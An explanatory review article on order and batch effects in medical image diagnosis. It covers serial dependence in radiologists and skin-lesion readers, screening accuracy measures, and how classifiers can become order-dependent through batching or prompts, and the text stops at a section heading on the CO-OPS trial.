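# Order and batch effects in medical image classifiers and in human-AI diagnostic reading

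## What an order effect is

Radiologists, pathologists and other trained readers usually go through the scans of many patients in a row, and software works through the same scans one at a time or in groups. Each patient's result should depend on that patient alone. An order effect is a change in the judgment of an image caused only by the order in which unrelated images or other inputs appear. The idea comes from psychology. *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* (Alamudun, Paulus and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1995 report in which Laming found that experienced pathologists made systematic errors on cervical smears because successive cases interacted in their minds.

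Suppose a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts of a woman without symptoms, shows a faint, slightly irregular density that one competent reader would follow up and another would let pass. A reader might see it straight after an obvious cancer on one list, or after a plainly normal mammogram on another. Neither preceding mammogram has any bearing on hers. Some things, such as the time spent on the image, may properly differ between the two readings, but the description of the density and the decision whether to call the woman back for further examination should be the same. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, call this independence from the preceding case a main underlying assumption of radiological screening, and they ran an experiment because they doubted it.

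### The formal condition

Write *x* for the image and *h* for the history, meaning everything else that the reader or program has taken in: earlier images, its own earlier answers, images it processes alongside *x*, surrounding text. Write *f*(*x*, *h*) for the resulting judgment. There is no order effect if

*f*(*x*, *h*) = *f*(*x*, *h′*)

for any two unrelated histories *h* and *h′*.

A human reader shows no order effect if the probability of each answer to an image is the same whatever the reader saw before it. The comparison has to be between probabilities because a reader who sees the same image twice under the same conditions may still answer differently. Readers also commonly disagree with each other. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women in the English screening programme whose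 mammograms two readers had judged without knowing each other's answer. The readers disagreed on 6.4% of first screens and 2.8% of later ones. Such disagreement is not evidence of an order effect unless a study shows that the answers depend on what the readers saw before.

The word "unrelated" carries much of the weight here. Let *d* stand for the presence of disease and *k* for what the reader legitimately knows about the patient, such as her age and the disease rate among women like her. A history is unrelated if

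P(*d* | *x*, *k*, *h*) = P(*d* | *x*, *k*),

that is, if a perfect reasoner who already had *x* and *k* would not change the probability of disease on learning *h*. Harm plays no part in the condition. A reader whom the previous cancer makes jumpy, and who therefore catches a real cancer in the next woman, has still shown an order effect.

### Accuracy in 1,000 screened people

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, report outcomes for 117,709 screening examinations at two Norwegian centres, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus meeting settles doubtful cases. The counts below are their results scaled down to 1,000 people with one examination each, and rounded. "Cancer" includes interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds.

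| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Not called back | 2 | 966 | 968 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 8 in 1,000 or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the readers call back, which is 6 of 8 in the table and 79% in the unrounded data. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom the readers do not call back, 966 of 992 or about 97%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who gets called back, which is 3.2%, and about one in five of those called back has cancer.

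All four measures are totals, so an order effect can leave them unchanged. Suppose the reading list is reshuffled, and five healthy women who would have been called back no longer are, while five other healthy women are called back instead. Every number in the table stays the same, but ten women have had a different outcome for no medical reason.

A similar effect has appeared in speech recognition. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) describes a network that classified 9,981 recordings in one order and then in reverse. Accuracy changed by 0.47 percentage points, a net difference of about 47 recordings, but 531 individual decisions changed. This is a flip rate of 5.3%, where the flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes under at least one reordering of the same inputs. The result doesn't show how often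 medical classifiers behave this way, but it does show that comparing accuracy before and after a reshuffle is the wrong way to measure an order effect, because the comparison can miss most of the changed decisions.

### From pixels to a score, and from a score to a decision

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. The mammograms that Manassi and colleagues took from a public database measure roughly 2,000 by 4,500 pixels, so each holds about nine million numbers. An image classifier is a program that turns such a grid into a score for each possible label.

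Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small grids of weights across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be an edge or a bright speck. The next layer does the same to the resulting map of sums, so later layers respond to larger patterns, and the last layer combines the results into a score. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs images with known diagnoses through the network, compares each score with the diagnosis, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

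To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold *t*, and the rule is then to act if the score is at least *t*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which every examination above a preset risk score went to the consensus conference, even if no radiologist had picked it out. The third-reader study itself used Transpara, a commercial convolutional network for mammograms, which Larsen and colleagues ran retrospectively on their Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave 10.7% of examinations its top score of 10, and these contained 83% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 would flag 31.6% of examinations and 92% of the cancers.

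AUC describes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Transpara's newer version had an AUC of 0.928, so it ranked such a pair correctly about 93 times in 100. But if some history raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would not change, even though patients just under the threshold would cross it.

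A stateless classifier's output depends only on the current input and fixed parameters. Its score is *g*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights after training. The formula has no *h*, so the condition for no order effect holds automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a related term, "locked". Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The software the FDA had cleared by then was typically locked. An adaptive algorithm may give a different output for the same input after it has learned from use.

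A locked program is not necessarily stateless. If it takes forty patients' images together as one input, it can return identical results every time it receives those forty, yet give a patient a different score when the other patients change. The speech network's weights were fixed throughout the test, but its output still depended on order because one step sent different recordings through shared processing lanes. The order dependence vanished when the researchers isolated the recordings from one another.

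### How other cases get in

Order affects people's readings most directly through earlier images. A lesion can look more like the previous one than it really is, an effect psychologists call serial dependence. Manassi and colleagues measured it at about 13% in radiologists who matched simulated lesions in a laboratory task.

A reader's earlier responses are a separate source of order effects. A reader who has just entered "malignant" may be more likely to enter it again, or less likely, whatever the two images looked like. In normal reading, the effects of earlier images and earlier responses are hard to separate because an image with an obvious cancer usually gets the answer "cancer". Alamudun and colleagues tried to separate them. Three board-certified radiologists and seven residents read the same 100 mammograms, each in a different random order, while a device tracked their eyes. The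 researchers then analyzed the breast density in up to five preceding cases, the reader's decisions on those cases and the complexity of the reader's gaze path as distinct factors. All three appeared in combinations that predicted the current decision. But the combinations varied from reader to reader, and the published table lists only some of the significant ones, so I would not use it to judge which source mattered most.

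Unlike a person, software can judge an image differently depending on which other images it processes in the same pass. Sometimes this is deliberate. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) presents a method that scores a patient's scan by comparing it with the other patients' scans in the group. On 180 brain scans, its performance held up in groups of 30 or more, but in groups of 15 its average precision in ranking individual points in the scan by suspicion fell from 34.3% to 21.3%. Dependence can also come from batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales features and in some settings calculates its mean and variance from the images in the same pass.

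The last source is the prompt. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, and anything in that input may affect the answer, including the order of the answer options. *MedJev* (2026) tested a medical model of this kind by shuffling the options under three random seeds. Mean accuracy fell only from 69.06% to 68.10%. Accuracy did not fall on a pneumonia test with fixed labels, but it fell by 13.1% and 9.4% on two benchmarks with free-form options. The study did not test whether showing one patient's image before another's changes the answer.

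"Batch" has more than one meaning in this field. To a radiologist, it is a set of examinations that one person reads in one session. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol of an English trial, gives the typical batch size as 30 to 50 women's mammograms. At the average pace of two women a minute, that takes 15 to 25 minutes, usually without a break. Both readers normally read the batch in the same order, so the same examinations come before a given woman's both times, and the second reading does not necessarily cancel an order effect.

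Engineers use "batch" to mean a compute batch, a set of images that a model processes together in one pass, mostly for speed. A model might process one reading batch of 40 mammograms as five compute batches of eight.

Laboratory scientists call it a "batch effect" when images from one scanner, or tissue slides from one round of staining, share a tint or contrast unrelated to disease. A batch effect can badly mislead a classifier, but it is a property of the image *x* and stays the same wherever the image appears in a list. Batch and order effects become hard to tell apart only when a hospital sorts its list by scanner, because each image's neighbours then share its tint. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem from deploying Google's mammography software at 12 English sites, where the incoming data differed enough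 from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting. Reordering the patients would not have fixed this, because the shift was in the data as a whole.

### Proper and improper use of history

Good readers use information from outside the current image. The clearest example is the same patient's earlier scan, which shows whether a density is new. *A Review of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Sequential Mammograms* summarises an experiment in which three radiologists read 150 sets of mammograms with and without the earlier views. With the earlier views, specificity rose from 87% to 96%, but the average number of cancers found fell from 40 to 37. In English figures from Quinn and colleagues, readers similarly recalled fewer women at later screens (3.0%) than at first screens (7.5%), with nearly equal cancer detection (0.89% and 0.83%). Some of the difference in recall may be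 due to age, since women at first screens are younger.

Software advice about the patient's own image is also related information, although readers can misuse it by moving too little from a first opinion (anchoring) or by following the software against better evidence (automation bias).

A sound judgment also takes account of the disease rate, if it is known. At a prevalence of 0.8%, a finding that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it implies a probability of cancer of about 7%. A reader who has just seen several cancers in a row, and mistakenly judges as if the rate were 5%, would put the probability for the same finding in the same woman at about 34%. If the reader did not know the rate, however, the run of cancers would be evidence about it, which complicates experiments. Half of the mammograms in the study by Alamudun and colleagues were malignant, and the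 researchers concede that they cannot tell whether their readers had simply revised their expectations for the test set.

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, found an example in medical practice, though it involves ordering tests rather than reading images. For ten days after diagnosing a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, emergency physicians tested breathless patients for clots more often, with the rate rising 1.4 percentage points from an average of 9.0%. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* calls this kind of habit the "last case bias". One patient's clot does not cause the next patient's, so the earlier diagnosis seems unrelated to the next patient's risk. The study was observational, and Ly could not determine whether the extra tests were excessive or corrected earlier undertesting.

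Infections are a harder case. If eight chest X-rays come from one ward and the first three show pneumonia, the reader may look at the fourth with more suspicion, provided the infection can spread. A person's risk of infection depends on whom that person contacts. *Use of Contact Networks to Estimate Potential Pathogen Risk Exposure in Hospitals* calls this pattern "dependent happenings", and Myall (2022), in *Prediction of hospital-onset COVID-19 infections using dynamic networks of patient contact*, concludes that contact networks robustly predict which inpatients will catch the virus. The neighbours' films therefore change P(*d*) and count as related.

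The suspicion is justified because the patients share a ward, which is equally true of the patient whose film came first. Once the reader has seen all eight films, the final reports should be the same whatever the sequence. If the reader passes the first film as clear, then discovers the outbreak and never goes back, order has affected the result even though all the information was legitimate.

The other hard case is a list that contains two scans of one patient under different numbers. The first scan is medically relevant to the second, so the history is related whether or not the reader knows it. A reader who recognises an old surgical clip and compares the two scans is using evidence soundly, but should then confirm the match. If the reader recognises nothing, and seeing the first lesion only makes the second look more like it, the influence is improper in its mechanism, because a similar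 lesion in another patient would have had the same effect. Researchers could test for this by replacing the first scan with one of a similar lesion from another patient.

A stateless classifier scores two scans of the same patient separately, so neither scan affects the other's score. If a method instead judges each scan against the others in its group, a lesion that appears in both scans could look less unusual than it should. Experimenters who shuffle images to look for order effects therefore need to know which images come from the same patient. The Norwegian data set of 117,709 examinations, for example, came from 47,840 women, about two and a half examinations each.

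## Pull toward the previous image in human readers

Psychologists call the pull toward what a person has just seen or judged serial dependence. Someone who sees a line tilted slightly clockwise, and then a vertical line, tends to report the second line as tilted slightly clockwise too. Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, pooled more than 100 publications on it. Of 22 that measured the size of the pull for tilted lines, 19 found attraction, and the median peak pull was 2.2 degrees. Other experiments have found serial dependence for number, colour, position and faces. The review included only peer-reviewed articles that described themselves as studies of serial dependence, so it may overstate how regularly the effect appears.

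The pull is largest when the two images are similar but distinguishable. If they are identical, there is no difference for the pull to reduce, and if they are very different, they hardly affect each other. The pull also fades within seconds and weakens as the distance between the two objects grows. Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, found signs of both limits when they asked people to estimate the number of dots in brief displays that repeated a few trials later. Two estimates of the same display were more independent when more time separated them, and when the dots appeared in different parts of the visual field. An object that a person barely attended to also exerts less pull on the next one.

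### When carry-over helps

Outside the laboratory, what a person sees usually stays the same from moment to moment, apart from brief interruptions such as a blink or a shadow. Combining the current view with recent ones therefore removes some of the noise. A short calculation shows how much weight to give the recent views.

Let *s* be the true value of some feature of the current image, such as the irregularity of a lesion's outline, measured from its mean, and let *S* be its variance. The reader gets only a noisy observation *y* = *s* + noise, where the noise has variance *N* and is independent from one image to the next. Let *y′* be the observation of the previous image and *r* the correlation between the true values of successive images. The reader estimates *s* as *ay* + *by′*, and the task is to find the weights *a* and *b* that minimize the average squared error.

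At the best weights, the error is uncorrelated with both observations, because otherwise a small change in *a* or *b* would reduce it further. This gives two equations:

*S* = *a*(*S* + *N*) + *brS*

*rS* = *arS* + *b*(*S* + *N*)

Solving them for the weight on the previous observation gives

*b* = *rSN* / [(*S* + *N*)² − *r*²*S*²].

If successive cases are unrelated, *r* is zero and so is *b*, however poor the image. The weight *b* is also zero if there is no noise, because the current image is then enough on its own. Otherwise, the weight on the past relative to the present, *b*/*a*, equals *rN* / [*N* + *S*(1 − *r*²)], which rises from zero toward *r* as the noise *N* grows. Earlier experiments are at least roughly consistent with this, since they found that people were pulled more strongly toward the previous image when the current one was more uncertain.

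Take *S* = *N* = 1 and *r* = 0.5. The best weight on the previous observation is 0.5 / (4 − 0.25), or 0.133, and the best weight on the current one is 0.467. Suppose the reader observes an irregularity of 1 in the current lesion and 3 in the previous one. The estimate is 0.467 + 0.400, or about 0.87. A reader who ignored the previous lesion would halve the current observation, because half of its variance is noise, and answer 0.5. Over many images, the average squared errors are:

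| | Ignoring the previous image | Using the weights for *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successive cases related (*r* = 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Successive cases unrelated (*r* = 0) | 0.500 | 0.538 |

The pull toward the previous image reduces error by about 7% when that image is informative about the current one and increases it by about 8% when it isn't. With these weights, the break-even correlation is about 0.27. The correlation is normally far higher between two glances at the same lesion, but it is zero between lesions in successive patients on a shuffled list.

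In people, the pull weakens when the difference between the two images is large, which makes sense if a big change usually means a new object. A fixed weight on the previous image would instead make the pull grow in proportion to the difference. It's less clear why the pull persists in tasks where the sequence is random. *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning* suggests that the bias may be a by-product of learning, as each trial slightly updates an internal template for the decision.

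### Radiologists and simulated lesions

Manassi and colleagues tested whether radiologists show the pull in a task where the previous image does not help them. They recruited fifteen radiologists (eleven experts, three residents and one fellow) at the 2019 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago, and analysed data from the thirteen who finished. The simulated lesions were blurred, light-grey blobs. The researchers drew three arbitrary shapes and morphed each into the next in small steps, producing a closed loop of 147 shapes.

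On each trial, a random shape from the loop appeared for 500 milliseconds on an enlarged section of a real mammogram, slightly away from where the radiologist was looking. A noise pattern then covered the screen, followed by another random shape. The radiologist used the arrow keys to move this shape around the loop until it matched the remembered lesion, which took 3.2 seconds on average. Each session had 255 trials. The order was random, so *r* and the best weight on the previous lesion were both zero.

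For every trial, the researchers calculated the difference *x* from the current lesion to the previous one and the error *y* from the current lesion to the radiologist's answer, both in steps around the loop. If, relative to the current lesion, the previous lesion was ten steps clockwise and the answer was one step clockwise, then *x* = 10 and *y* = 1. The errors average zero at every value of *x* if there is no serial dependence, but *y* tends to have the same sign as *x* if answers are pulled toward the previous lesion.

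The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's errors. With its constants collected into one factor *c*, it is

*y* = *c* sin(*x*) e^(κ cos *x*),

where *x* is now an angle, so that 147 steps make 360 degrees. The curve is the derivative of the von Mises distribution, which is the circular counterpart of the bell curve. It passes through zero where the two lesions are identical, rises to a peak as they become less alike, and comes back to zero on the far side of the loop. Differences in the other direction produce a trough of the same depth. The parameter κ sets where the peak lies: a κ of zero puts it a quarter of the way round, about 37 steps off, and a κ of 1.15 puts it at 20 steps. Half the height from trough to peak is the measure of bias, in other words the average pull at the degree of similarity where the pull is greatest. A negative value would mean that the previous lesion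 pushes answers away.

The bias was positive in twelve of the thirteen radiologists (p < 0.001 for the group). The lesion two images back also had a significant effect on this measure (p = 0.01), but the lesion three images back did not (p = 0.09).

The headline figure of 13% comes from a simpler calculation on the same data. The researchers took only the pairs of lesions within 17 steps of each other, where the curve is nearly straight, and fitted a line to the errors. Its slope was 0.132, so a previous lesion ten steps away shifted the answer by about 1.3 steps. The paper's abstract describes this as the pull on an average trial, which overstates it, because with random shapes only about a quarter of trials fall within 17 steps, and the pull weakens beyond the peak. By this measure the effect of the lesion two images back was not significant (p = 0.30), so the evidence for it is weaker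 than for the effect of the immediately preceding lesion. The weight of 0.133 in the worked example is close to 0.132 by coincidence, since that example used convenient numbers.

As a check, the researchers repeated the curve fitting with the *next* lesion in place of the previous one. Nobody can be influenced by a random shape that has not appeared yet, so an apparent pull toward it would point to an artefact in the data or analysis. They found a bias of 0.27 steps, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.50), and similar results for the lesions two and three ahead.

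The pull was real but modest next to the radiologists' other errors. When the previous lesion was 17 steps away from the current one, a 13% pull moved the answer by 2.2 steps, while the average error in the task was 9.2 steps. The researchers also divided the loop into three categories, one around each original shape, and looked at answers that fell in the wrong category. By chance, a third of these should match the category of the previous lesion. The actual share was about 41%, 8 percentage points higher. The paper presents this as 8% more misclassifications, but the calculation measures which category the wrong answers fell into and doesn't show how much the total number of errors rose.

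Training seemed to make little difference. Eleven students without medical training had a slope of 0.143 on the same task, and the two groups' biases toward the previous lesion did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). *Super recognizers* reported a similar result for people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, whose pull in a shape-matching task was 3.4 steps, compared with 3.7 in ordinary participants.

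Location may be an exception. The lesions appeared at random positions on a circle around the centre of the screen. In radiologists the pull disappeared when successive lesions were on nearly opposite sides of the circle, up to about 9 centimetres apart on the laptop, whereas in students it did not weaken with distance. However, the decline in radiologists was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ significantly at any of the three distances, so it is too early to conclude that expertise limits the pull to nearby lesions.

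### Motor habit

A person who has just used the arrow keys to reach one shape might tend to stop near it again out of habit, in which case the bias would not reflect how lesions look. The random starting shape makes this less likely, because repeating the same key presses would usually lead to a different shape. The bias's dependence on similarity also counts against this explanation, because a response habit should carry over between any two lesions.

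*Serial dependence in a simulated clinical visual search task* (Manassi, Kristjánsson and Whitney, 2019) had already reported a more direct test, in which twelve untrained observers assigned similar shapes on a background of visual noise to category A, B or C. On about a third of the trials, the dot they had to look at turned red after the shape had gone, and they had to press the space bar instead of classifying the shape. On the following trial, wrong answers still favoured the category of the unclassified shape by about 7 percentage points, the same as after an ordinary trial. The effect should have disappeared if it came from repeating a response.

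This rules out a habit of pressing a particular key. It doesn't entirely rule out a repeated decision, because the red dot came after the shape, so an observer who expected to classify the shape may already have thought "B" before learning that no answer was needed.

In the same study's second experiment, eleven observers could move their eyes freely and had to find the shape before classifying it. The bias fell to 5 points and came only from the immediately preceding shape, whereas in the first experiment it had reached back three trials, or about 12 seconds. It also occurred only when the two shapes were within 12.5 degrees of visual angle of each other. Searching for a shape is much closer to a radiologist's work than staring at a fixed dot, as observers did in the first experiment, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to how radiologists read images.

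### More realistic images

Grey blobs on a mammogram do not look like cancer, so Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023) used more realistic images in *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*. They trained a generative adversarial network on real mammograms with benign or malignant findings. One part of such a network generates images, the other classifies images as real or generated, and training continues until the second part often misclassifies them. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, many clinicians could not distinguish the generated images from real mammograms at the same low resolution of 256 by 256 pixels.

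The network turns a list of 512 numbers into an image, and similar lists give similar images. The researchers moved in small steps between three such lists to make a loop of 147 mammograms in which the tissue and the tumour's size and position changed gradually. They made 20 of these loops and assigned four people to each. The 80 participants were students and other affiliates of the University of California, Berkeley, and none was a trained reader. The researchers excluded three who kept pressing the space bar without adjusting anything.

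The task was otherwise the same as the radiologists', with a 500-millisecond view followed by matching. All 20 loops showed a pull toward the previous mammogram. The pull averaged 2.8 steps from one image back and 1.4 steps from two back, and there was none from three back. The check with the next image worked less well than before, because it showed a modest bias where there should have been none. The effects of the two preceding images were significantly larger than that bias, but part of each figure may be an artefact.

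The effect therefore does not depend on artificial shapes. But the study was less realistic in another way, because the participants were not radiologists and had no diagnosis to make. The researchers write that their caveats prevent them from concluding that serial dependence affects image interpretation in clinical practice.

*Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments (2023)* comes closer to a diagnostic task. It uses 758,139 judgments that 1,137 people made in a phone app run by Centaur Labs, a medical AI company. Most users were medical students, and some were residents. The app showed them real magnified photographs of skin lesions one at a time. They labeled each lesion "benign" or "malignant" at their own pace, and the app then told them whether they were right. They could earn money from a pool of about $50 per task.

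The researchers gave each lesion a malignancy score from −100, if every user had called it benign, to 100, if every user had called it malignant. They then sorted the judgments by how far the current lesion's score was from the previous lesion's. Performance was worst at intermediate distances, where sensitivity fell by up to 5.4 percentage points, specificity fell by up to 3.5 and the error rate rose by up to 4.1. On a smoothed curve, the increase in error rate linked to an earlier lesion shrank from 3.1 percentage points for the lesion immediately before to 0.6 for the lesion four back.

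The figures above are what remained after the researchers subtracted the result of the same analysis run with the *following* lesion, which cannot have influenced the answer. This subtraction largely controls for the difficulty of the lesion being judged. A lesion that divides opinion is hard to judge whatever comes before it, and its score is near zero, so its distance from most other lesions is moderate. Difficulty is therefore related to distance, and the relation is the same whether distance is measured to the previous lesion or the following one.

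When they instead sorted the lesions by visual similarity, as measured by a neural network, the results were less uniform. The error rate was up to 3.4 points higher after a similar-looking lesion than after a dissimilar one, and specificity was up to 7.5 points lower. There was no significant change in sensitivity or in *d′*, which measures how well someone separates malignant from benign lesions regardless of how readily they answer "malignant". The pattern looks more like a change in how readily people called a lesion malignant than a loss of ability to tell malignant from benign.

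The app data therefore show that order affects yes-or-no diagnoses of real lesions, even when users can take as much time as they want. The cause is less clear. Users read the correct answer after every lesion, so the pull could come partly from that answer rather than entirely from the lesion's appearance. The feedback did not remove the bias. Clinical readers get no such immediate feedback, and trained dermatologists usually have the patient's history and can examine the skin.

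### Two states in the same readers

An average pull can hide periods when the pull is stronger, absent or reversed. In the conference abstract *Latent perceptual states modulate sequential biases in dermatology judgments*, Wolters, Veilnhammer and colleagues (2026) looked for such periods in the app data. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a reader switches between unobserved states. Each state has its own pattern of answers, and the reader has some probability of switching states from one trial to the next. The fitting procedure uses only the answers to estimate the patterns and switching probabilities that best explain the sequence.

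A two-state model fitted far better than a one-state model. The previous lesion attracted the current judgment in the first state and repelled it in the second, where classification accuracy was 14% higher. The researchers interpret the first state as an internal mode, in which people attend less and rely on what they have just seen, and the second as an external mode, in which they engage more closely with the image. *Hidden Markov models reveal attractive and repulsive perceptual modes* describes a similar pair of states in a laboratory task where people judged the average tilt of 36 lines.

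If this is right, the small average effect in the app data is a mixture of two opposite biases, and a reader with no pull on average could still make order-dependent judgments much of the time. Removing the pull could leave most of the 14% gap in place, because inattention would lower accuracy by itself and might also increase the pull. The two-state model fits better than the one-state model, but this does not establish that there are exactly two states, because with 750,000 judgments any lasting variation in how people answer would favour adding a second.

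### Full mammograms with eye tracking

Among these experiments, the one by Alamudun and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory most resembles normal mammogram reading. Its ten radiologists and residents viewed complete four-view mammograms on two displays, could manipulate the images, and marked and rated any suspicious mass on the standard clinical scale. This realism meant giving up control over similarity, since the study has no loop of shapes. The study also measures whether earlier cases help to predict a decision, rather than whether they pull the decision toward them.

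For each reader, the researchers trained a program to predict the reader's decision on one mammogram after learning from their other decisions. They scored it with the *f*-score, a measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With information about the current case alone, the average score across the ten readers was 0.51. Adding the preceding case raised the average to 0.54, with scores rising for eight readers and falling for two. The models achieved most of the 64% improvement over random guessing, which the paper emphasises, without information about earlier cases.

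The study is compatible with serial dependence in realistic reading but does not demonstrate it. A gain of 0.03 in ten people is weak evidence, and it does not show whether readers were pulled toward the previous image or away from it. Even if no image affects the next, a reader's consecutive decisions will resemble each other if their standards drift over a session or if they get tired and start passing more cases. The residents with the least training were the most predictable, with an average score of 0.66, and the researchers suggest that they may be more susceptible to context. However, there were only three such residents, and the researchers say the data are insufficient to establish this.

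### Perception, memory or decision

The experiments so far do not show which step of the task the previous image affects. The current lesion might look more like the last one. Alternatively, the reader might see it correctly but misremember it a few seconds later, or remember it correctly but choose an answer too close to the previous one. Manassi and colleagues say their results cannot separate these possibilities. In a matching task, the radiologist has to look, remember and choose on every trial, which makes the effects hard to tell apart.

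The argument that serial dependence occurs in perception starts from the idea that a visual system that combines past and present should see better when the two agree. Maldonado Moscoso, Burr and Cicchini (2023), in *Serial dependence improves performance and biases confidence-based decisions*, showed people two noisy striped patches at once, one of which always had a repeated orientation, and let them choose which to judge. They reasoned that serial dependence should improve performance if it occurs in perception but only add a bias if it occurs at the decision stage, and they found an improvement. This is a good test of whether carry-over can be useful, but it is less decisive about the stage, because averaging a remembered orientation with the current one reduces noise at whichever stage it happens.

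The main evidence that the pull arises in memory comes from the effect of delay. If a person's memory of the current image drifts toward memories of earlier ones, the pull should grow the longer the person waits to answer. Manassi and colleagues cite work by Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito that found no pull at the moment of perception but a growing pull in visual working memory.

Recent evidence strengthens the case that the pull arises in decision rather than perception. *Serial dependence is a decision-level process, not a perceptual one* (Demczuk, Clarke and Yousif, 2026), a conference abstract, compared judgments of number, which people can perceive, with judgments of the value of coins, which they arguably cannot. When people estimated a quantity, both kinds of judgment showed a pull. When they only picked the larger of two, the pull was much weaker for number and not significant for value,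 and it was absent for number when the two displays were on the screen together. If the previous display had changed what people saw, the direct comparison should have revealed it. The pull for coin value also shows that the effect can occur without a perceptual feature, though the pull for visual features may have a different origin.

The previous *answer* may have an effect separate from that of the previous image. Researchers can use people's mistakes to tell the two apart. If the last shape was at step 10 but the person reported step 14, the next judgment might move toward 10 or toward 14. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* attributes the pull to the earlier answer. *Response boosts serial dependence in the numerosity estimation task* reports a stronger pull in number estimates when people had responded on the previous trial. In the space-bar experiment,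 the pull persisted without a classification, which suggests that an overt answer strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

The pull probably arises at more than one stage, whether perception, memory or decision, and the mix may well depend on the task. A radiologist who misremembers a lesion can look at it again, because the image stays on the screen. Memory errors are therefore less worrying in a reading room than in the laboratory, where the lesion disappeared before participants answered. Looking again would help less if the previous image changed how the lesion looked, or if the radiologist's decision was biased toward the previous one.

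### Routine diagnosis

These experiments show that trained radiologists judge a simulated lesion's shape to be closer to the previous lesion's than it is, and that the order of real skin lesions affects the answers of people who are mostly medical students. None of the experiments used readers' reports on their own patients. Serial dependence has not been shown to change the recall rate or the number of cancers found.

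The timing alone makes it hard to extrapolate from the lesion experiments to screening. The pull lasted about 10 to 12 seconds in the experiments, but English screening readers take about 30 seconds for each woman. A reader may move from one mammogram to the next almost immediately, so the pull could be present at first and fade before the decision. However, Manassi and colleagues point out that a radiologist takes only about two seconds on average to fixate the first mass, which is fairly close to the 500 milliseconds in their experiments. Much longer viewing can cause adaptation, which makes later images look less like the earlier ones.

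A real list also contains few lesions. At the Norwegian recall rate of 3.2%, a batch of 40 women would include one or two who are recalled, so one suspicious lesion would rarely come directly after a similar one. A normal mammogram followed by a faint abnormality is more common. The experiments with simulated lesions don't test that case, because every trial contained a lesion and the participants knew it. The skin-lesion data include benign images before malignant ones, but 43% of the images were malignant, and the researchers describe the effect of a realistic disease rate as an open question.

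A registered study of remote skin diagnosis aims to fill part of this gap. According to the copy of its record on Tundra Space, a website that lists clinical trials, pilot data have shown a strong bias in both untrained observers and expert clinicians. The researchers plan to enrol 10,120 people, find out how serial dependence affects their judgments, and then try to reduce it. The listed completion date is October 2032.

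## How reading changes over a session

Serial dependence comes from the last image or two, but readers may also change more slowly, over a whole batch. The evidence on these slower changes includes millions of readings from routine screening. It is hard to interpret because accuracy can rise or fall with position in the batch for quite different reasons.

A reader's attention may decline during a long, repetitive search for something rare. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance, and *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* gives radar operation as an example. Another possibility is adaptation, a change in visual sensitivity after exposure to similar images. After twenty normal mammograms, the reader's visual system may discount what the images have in common, so that an unusual feature stands out. Or the reader may raise the threshold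 for recall, requiring stronger evidence to recall the fortieth woman than the first, with attention and eyesight unchanged.

Signal detection theory, which Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, applies to screening, helps to tell these apart. Each mammogram gives the reader an impression of how likely cancer is. The impressions from healthy women form one bell curve, and those from women with cancer form another that lies higher up and overlaps it. The reader recalls every woman whose impression exceeds the threshold. If the two curves are equally wide, the distance between their centres is

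*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity),

where *z*(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity but leaves *d′* where it was.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Falls | Rises if the reader overlooks features, falls if judgments get noisier | No firm prediction |
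| Adaptation | Holds or rises | Rises | Falls |
| Higher threshold | Falls | Rises | Probably falls, as fewer cases need a second look |

The predictions for reading time are a weak test of adaptation, since people speed up at most tasks as they settle in. The idea that adaptation preserves sensitivity is still a hypothesis, because a reader who discounts the usual tissue could miss a lesion that resembles it.

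Loss of vigilance and a higher recall threshold can both lower sensitivity and raise specificity, but usually in different proportions. A reader who passes one mammogram in ten as normal through inattention loses a tenth of the correct recalls and a tenth of the false ones. A higher threshold removes a much larger share of the false recalls than of the correct ones, because most cancers that readers catch look suspicious enough to be well above it.

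### The CO-OPS trial

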